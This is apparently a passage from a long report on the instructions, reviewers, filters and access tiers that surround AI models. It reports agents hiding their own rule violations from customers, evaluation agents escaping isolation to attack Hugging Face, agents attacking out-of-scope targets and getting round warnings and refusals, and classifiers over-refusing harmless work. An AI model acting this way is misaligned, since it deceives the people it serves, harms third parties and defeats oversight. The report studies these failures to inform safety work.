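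The reviewer gives the clearest evidence that a harness can improve conduct. It reduced rule-breaking to 6.4% of cases, from 9.6% with the plain tool loop. It didn't make the models refuse legitimate requests more often, although Huyut had predicted it would. It used about 1.8 times as many input tokens as the plain loop.

But a reviewer that is a copy of the same model can miss the same errors as the agent. Customers had 14 days to withdraw from a credit agreement, and the models often miscounted the days. They handled 66.7% of these cases correctly with or without the reviewer. The models had their private reasoning turned off, so stronger settings might have reduced these errors.

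The agent's messages to the customer often concealed its violations. In 26% of the 287 cases with a violation, two other models acting as judges agreed that the agent had denied doing what it had just done. Typically, the agent processed a withdrawal after the deadline, then told the customer that it was too late to withdraw. Huyut had written the customer's second message in advance. It asked for an exception as though the agent had refused, which may have prompted some of the denials.

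The harness probably also contributed. Denials were most common, at 41% of violations, in the pipeline, where the model writes its list of actions before its message. In several cases, the model identified its date error while writing the message, after it had put the withdrawal on the list. As with a schema that puts the answer before the reasoning, reversing the order might prevent some of these violations.

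### Two tests of whether agents stay within scope

An agent can also break an unwritten rule, such as not attacking computers outside its task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's investigation in August 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose was to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. The models could only have described such an attack if they had lacked tools, and proper isolation would have kept them from reaching Hugging Face even with tools.

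OpenAI then built a test with a similar temptation. In a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI chose extremely difficult exercises and planted a second, easier-to-reach flag outside the task, in the software that ran the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went after the second flag in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 55.4% for Sol at its highest reasoning effort.

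The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for the government, got the opposite ranking. In its simulation, an agent could carry out a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it relies on. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and the targets were out of scope. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI described independent tests of this kind in its system card but left them out of its launch announcement.

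Other tests give still more rates for the same two models:

| Tester | Conduct counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attacking the planted flag | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI | Looking for a way around a warning or an access block | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI | Trying to get around a reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| AISI | Completing an unrequested supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
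| AISI | Cheating in other cybersecurity tasks | 12.6% | Not given |

The last row comes from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Sol's rates range from 5% to 64%, so no single figure describes how well a model respects limits.

The two scope tests may have given different results because they involved different kinds of violation. The flag OpenAI planted gave Astra a way to cheat on a test, and OpenAI says Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions. Astra may have learned to avoid cheating more reliably than it learned to leave other people's software alone. Safeguards don't explain the difference, because OpenAI ran its test without production safeguards and AISI turned off OpenAI's classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous cyber activity.

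The tests also counted different things. OpenAI counted substantial attacks whether or not they worked, while AISI counted completed ones, which require skill as well as willingness. If both models attempted a supply-chain attack in 40% of runs, Astra would reach 29.2% if 73% of its attempts succeeded, and Sol would reach 6.3% if about 16% did. A difference in skill that large is plausible, since OpenAI reports success rates on recent software flaws of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol. Astra could therefore be more dangerous than Sol when it leaves its scope, even if it is no more willing to do so.

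Astra's zero in OpenAI's test is also limited evidence, as OpenAI acknowledges. The test covered only two planted targets, and in another test Astra went around warnings in 19% of runs. Even if a test found no violations in 300 runs, for example, the true rate could be as high as 1%.

Clear instructions didn't always keep agents in scope either. In another AISI evaluation, described by OpenAI, the prompt listed the practice networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. AISI identified 19 incidents, two involving Sol. Most of the others involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Willison. No isolation failed, unlike in the Hugging Face incident, because AISI had deliberately given the agents live internet access. Willison found the attacks on real targets unsurprising, given that access and the disabled classifiers.

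### How much protection a wrapper adds

OpenAI's tests on office software show how much an extra layer of instructions can help. The company gives its agents a confirmation policy, which sets out when to stop and ask the user, for example before making a purchase. The table shows how often each model caused harm, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in tasks designed to provoke mistakes.

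| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy more than halved the rate for each of the GPT-5.6 models but made little difference to Astra. In another test, auto-review, a second model that checks risky commands, reduced Sol's rate of unsafe computer use from 22.0% to 4.3% and Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%. In both tests, Astra without the extra layer did better than Sol with it. Better training can therefore achieve more than a good wrapper, though OpenAI ran these tests on its own models and chose the tasks.

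Some layers reduce harm without changing what the model attempts. Cartagena and Teixeira added a program that blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from the results. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, although the experiment could have missed a change of less than about 10 percentage points. But the share of runs in which personal data reached the user fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. Testers and approved customers who run the model without the layer don't get this protection.

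So wrappers do add protection, and good conduct in chat can still give false assurance. Chat tests have some value, since a refusal in chat halved the risk for Llama, and conversations about ethical dilemmas improved Claude's conduct with tools. But Qwen3's 75% refusal rate in chat would badly mislead someone who planned to give it access to financial or medical records. That person would need to test the model with the tools, instructions and checks it will have in use, and to look at a log of its actions as well as its replies.

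The log also shows which mistakes need a different kind of check. For rules that depend on a date or a total, Huyut recommends ordinary code in the harness. That code would count the 14 days correctly every time and block a late withdrawal even if the model and its reviewer had approved it.

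## Who may use a model with fewer layers around it

A filter outside a model only stops people who have to go through it. AI companies now offer some models with different filters for different customers, and vet the customers who get the less restricted version. They have also been closing older interfaces that let anyone send a model plain text for it to continue.

### One Claude model under two names

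Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is open to the public, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted people and organisations.

When someone asks Fable 5.1 for help with a restricted task, Anthropic usually passes the request to one of its Opus models. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, this applies to life sciences research and several kinds of security work, including writing exploits (working attacks on software flaws) and penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission). Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code, but requests to scan compiled programs go to Opus. So these safeguards sometimes switch the request to a different model, which none of the wrappers in the earlier cases did.

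Because Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share weights, comparing them gives a rare direct measurement of how much safeguards lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4, the set of command-line jobs used earlier to compare harnesses, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. When Fable's safeguards stepped in on cybersecurity tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 did those tasks instead. Anthropic gives no margin of error for this test, but the standard error on a related one was 3.5 to 4.5 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The average is also a poor guide to how the safeguards affect any one user. Someone who writes ordinary business software may never notice them, but they may keep a penetration tester from using Fable 5.1 for most work.

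Anthropic has two programs for people who need fewer restrictions. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals Mythos 5.1 with biology safeguards designed for research and keeps all the other safeguards. The Cyber Verification Program offered Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards at launch, with Mythos models to follow. Only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at first. Companies with a Claude Enterprise plan can use it indirectly through Claude Security, which scans their code and suggests patches.

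Mythos 5.1 still has substantial layers around it. It has the same post-training as Fable 5.1, and in Anthropic's tests it refused malicious agent tasks about as often as other recent Claude models.

### Access to Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days later, the model could review code and write patches but refused to create proof-of-concept exploits, according to OpenAI. Defenders use these to check that a flaw is real and that a patch stops it. The company planned to loosen the safeguards for some customers through Daybreak, its cybersecurity program. By late November 2026, OpenAI offered these levels of access:

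| Access | Who can have it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Code review, threat modelling and patching, with standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber |
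| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a further approval | Use of a newer specialised model |

A freelance security researcher can normally get only Blue access, and so has to choose between Astra with standard safeguards and a less capable model that refuses less often. Someone with Blue access can get fewer refusals on Astra inside the workspace of an organisation approved for Red, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra.

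Even for Blue, OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, pay for a plan, prove their identity and use a physical security key. They must also switch to stricter account security that disables passwords and ordinary email recovery, so a person who loses every key may lose the account. Approval takes effect only when the user or an administrator turns Daybreak on. Customers may use it only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't give their own customers access.

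OpenAI's specialised models are less useful than the Claude pair for measuring the effect of safeguards. OpenAI described GPT-5.4-Cyber as fine-tuned for additional cyber capabilities, so its weights differed from those of the ordinary model. If GPT-6 Cyber was also fine-tuned this way, a higher score could come from either its training or its looser safeguards.

### False alarms

In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models. Anthropic's classifiers also affected people outside security work, and the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledged that a new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different models, told Axios that such interruptions were one reason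 his users wanted to rely less on Claude (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). His business benefits when customers spread their requests across models, but his account fits Anthropic's admission.

False alarms are hard to avoid because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 sessions are malicious, and a classifier catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or 999 sessions. Only about 9% of its alarms would be right. Cutting the false alarms by 60% would raise that share only to about 19%.

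Anthropic says its newer safeguards trigger 85% less often on harmless medical and elementary biology questions, and that Claude Code users should see about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also began to allow searches for flaws in source code, so the 60% figure doesn't measure the classifier's accuracy alone. Neither percentage shows how often the safeguards interrupt people now. According to the system card, Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards still trigger more readily than Opus 5's because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for a more capable model.

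If OpenAI's checks pause Astra in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. A false alarm could therefore delay a ChatGPT or Codex user by a minute, but end an unattended overnight job in the API.

### What remains of plain completion

OpenAI's first public interface for language models, released in June 2020, accepted one piece of free-form text and returned a continuation. It could also fill a gap if the developer supplied the text on both sides. The company added a chat interface in March 2023. By July, chat accounted for 97% of GPT model use through its API, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* announced that it had no plans to release new completion models publicly. OpenAI last updated the completion interface that month.

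Three models remained on OpenAI's completions endpoint in August 2026, according to its *Create completion* page: gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and the old base models davinci-002 and babbage-002. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for all three and recommended small chat models as replacements. By mid-November, OpenAI no longer listed them among its upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that it shut them down on schedule.

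Since the closure, outsiders can no longer check some of the evidence about wrappers in the ordinary way, because the 2023 chess results depended on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. OpenAI says it may sometimes sell dedicated capacity for a retired model, but a hobbyist is unlikely to buy it. The company is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning and will stop accepting new jobs from remaining customers on 6 January 2027. After that, an outsider would need some other arrangement with OpenAI to repeat the chess fine-tuning experiment on one of its current models.

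Plain completion is still available elsewhere, mostly for other kinds of model. xAI's *Legacy & Deprecated* still describes a completion interface, but the company's reasoning models don't support it. LM Studio's *Completions (Legacy)* describes one for models that people run on their own computers, and recommends using it with base models because chat models may produce unexpected tokens.

As a compromise within chat, developers could once write the first words of the assistant's reply and let the model continue. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* recommended this in 2025 for skipping introductions, enforcing a format or keeping a character consistent in role-play. It claimed a few prefilled sentences could sometimes greatly improve results, although the method didn't work with extended thinking. By April 2026, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 no longer supported prefilling, according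 to Classmethod's *I tried two patterns of Structured outputs with the Claude API* (2026).

Structured outputs, which make a reply follow a schema, replace one use of prefilling. A programmer who used to start the reply with an opening bracket can ask for a JSON list instead, but structured outputs don't help a novelist who used to start it with half a sentence in the narrator's voice. Prefilling also lets an attacker start a reply with words of agreement, which can make a refusal less likely, and that is a safety argument for removing it.

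Developers also get little access to the model's private reasoning. Claude's API returns it in encrypted blocks, which the developer's program sends back with the next message. Starting with Fable 5.1, new accounts that change the text before these blocks must drop them. Anthropic says the API otherwise returns an error, and that the model continues without the dropped reasoning. The rule will apply to existing accounts when they use future models.

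Anthropic introduced the rule to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs. The company says that people had edited Claude's context to extract its hidden reasoning, and that a copied model could spread without adequate safeguards. The rule also protects Anthropic from competitors. Some researchers edit conversations to see what changes, as Li and colleagues did when they replaced a model's replies with "Acknowledged". Under the rule, such researchers will have to work without the original reasoning.

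Downloaded base weights avoid most of these restrictions, since no company can withdraw a copy. Munjal and colleagues could compare base and chat versions of Llama 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 in 2026 because Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had published both. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and later releases may not include a base version. OpenAI published only chat versions of its gpt-oss models in 2025. Few people can run the largest models, because one with a trillion weights needs about a terabyte of memory even at one byte per weight.

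### Branching text instead of a conversation

Janus, who wrote *Simulators*, built Loom, an interface for writing with a language model. The writer enters an opening, and the model generates several possible continuations. The writer picks one, edits it if necessary and asks for more. Loom keeps the rejected versions as branches of a tree, so the writer can return to any earlier point and follow a different branch.

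Suppose half of a base model's continuations are good enough to keep, and a story needs ten of them in a row. Without anyone selecting continuations, the model would produce such a story about once in a thousand attempts (0.5¹⁰). If a writer can choose from four continuations at each step, the chance that at least one is good enough is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, and all ten steps succeed 52% of the time. The odds rise further if the writer can go back to an earlier branch.

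A base model whose text often wanders can therefore still be useful to a writer. But the finished story is partly the writer's work, so it doesn't show what the model would write unaided. Under the definition at the start, a comparison between Loom and a chat window would have to give the chat user as many drafts to choose from and as much time to edit.

Loom also addresses a problem designers often complain about, which is that an empty chat box hides what a system can do. A menu or slider shows the available choices, but a chat user has to guess what to ask for and how to phrase it. Earlier cases give this complaint some support. A chat user can't tell from the window that GPT-4o will play better chess if it first repeats the moves, or that asking for five stories with probabilities will make them more varied. In Loom, the branches show that the model could have continued differently.

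However, a plain completion box shows users even less about what the model can do than a chat box does. A chat user can at least ask the assistant, though the answer may be wrong. The designers' complaint is a reason to add buttons, branches and visible settings to chat products, but it gives little reason to bring back bare text prompts for everyone.

### What chat does well

Chat became popular partly because it takes little effort to use. Someone who wants a letter can ask for one, instead of composing a document whose likely continuation is that letter. When people compared outputs from InstructGPT and GPT-3, they mostly preferred InstructGPT's, even when GPT-3 received a more careful prompt than most users would write.

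Chat also makes replies easy to correct. A user can ask for a shorter reply or point out a mistake, whereas a user of plain completion has to rewrite the text and run it again. But as with instructions given in pieces, earlier replies can lead the model to wrong answers.

Chat is also more predictable. A chat model usually answers the question and stops, but output without the chat template sometimes breaks down into repetition. For a company that handles thousands of requests a day, predictability could matter more than variety.

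OpenAI also gave a security reason. Chat keeps a developer's instructions apart from users' text, which lowers the risk that commands hidden in that text will take over the model. The separation is incomplete because both still reach the model in one string, but a plain completion prompt has no standard markers to separate them.

The 97% share shows that developers switched to chat quickly, but it is weaker evidence that they preferred it. OpenAI was putting its new models into the chat interface, so anyone who wanted those models had to use it.

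### The argument for wider access

People who want more open access to models usually rely on three claims:

1. The usual layers hide some of what models can do.
2. Researchers and writers need what is hidden.
3. Users should be able to choose which layers they work with.

Chess, story variety and ARC-AGI-3 all provide examples of abilities that the layers around a model can hide. The main objection is that access to the base model is seldom the only remedy, or the best one. In all three cases, a better prompt or harness recovered much of what was missing. The layers do hide some abilities in some models, but this is mostly a reason to build better harnesses and offer more settings.

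Researchers have a strong case for access to leading base models, because they can't find out what post-training did to a leading model without its base version, and what they learn from smaller open models may not apply. Writers who want less typical stories have a reasonable case too, but they can use an open base model now and may not need the most capable one.

Companies could also meet researchers' needs without opening access to everyone. Anthropic already gives some outside evaluators versions of its models without harmlessness training. But this lets a company decide who may examine its product. Having an independent panel choose the researchers would reduce that problem, though not the risk that somebody leaks or steals the model.

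Claude Code showed how much a company's default settings matter, but customers have even less choice when a company retires a model they use. In *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about a wider set of shutdowns, one customer objected that people had spent a lot of time adjusting fine-tuned models to their needs. Another expected to move to open models before fine-tuning with OpenAI again. A few angry posts can't show how many customers feel this way, and OpenAI says use of the three completion models had been declining. Keeping an old model running also takes computing power that newer models could use.

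The more serious objection is that some choices endanger other people. If a user turns off a filter on exploits and attacks a computer, the computer's owner is harmed. This justifies checks on who may use Mythos 5.1 for security or biology, even though some honest applicants will wait or be refused. The objection is much weaker for a novelist who wants to write the start of the model's reply, or a chess player who wants gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct back.

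Giving users control over format can weaken safeguards, as prefilling and edited context show, so it is risky to restrict only the dangerous subjects and leave every other control to the user. A company could still run its classifiers on plain completions, and it could allow more freedom with older models whose abilities are already available in open ones. Cost is a better reason than safety for closing gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

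### Whether safety tests should use base models

The same uncertainty about hidden abilities affects tests of whether a model is dangerous. Some safety researchers want developers to test base models as well as chat models, because post-training may teach a model to stop showing an ability without removing it. They compare such a model to a chess program whose trainers reward it for putting up a good fight and punish it for winning. The program would lose every game, but it might still have the skill to win.

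Critics reply that developers don't train this way for most of the abilities that matter. A company wants its model to be good at programming and long tasks, so post-training rewards success at them. A base model would do worse at these tasks even with an excellent prompt, because it tends to lose track of the job or write something else. Testing the base model could therefore make a dangerous model look safe.

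They accept that the chess analogy fits subjects where developers want the model to fail, such as hacking and biological weapons. For these, they propose testing a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to follow instructions and perform well but not to refuse. If a chat model could complete half of a set of hacking tasks but refuses 80% of them, it will score about 10%. A helpful-only version should score near 50%, while the base model might score 5% because it rarely finishes a task.

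Supporters of base-model tests can accept that helpful-only models would score higher. But they worry, among other things, that creating a helpful-only model is risky, because it would help anyone who obtained it. Developers already create a base model as a step in making the product.

Current practice is closer to the critics' position. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 to test whether it could run influence campaigns. The score fell within the range Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk, but the company called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and measured the effect on simulated people. The system card elsewhere treats Mythos 5.1 as a guide to the model's underlying abilities, but the helpful-only version is a better guide for harmful tasks because Mythos 5.1 still refuses some requests. AISI turned off outside classifiers in its tests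 of Astra, but this also leaves trained refusals in place.

Base-model tests could still find something that the other tests miss. A model can lose facts in post-training, and a helpful-only version may lack them too. Base models also sometimes overtake post-trained ones when both get hundreds of attempts, which could help an attacker who can check answers quickly. Both possibilities matter most if outsiders can get the base weights, so a developer that plans to publish them has the strongest reason to test them. It should also test a lightly fine-tuned copy, since anyone who downloads the weights can make one.
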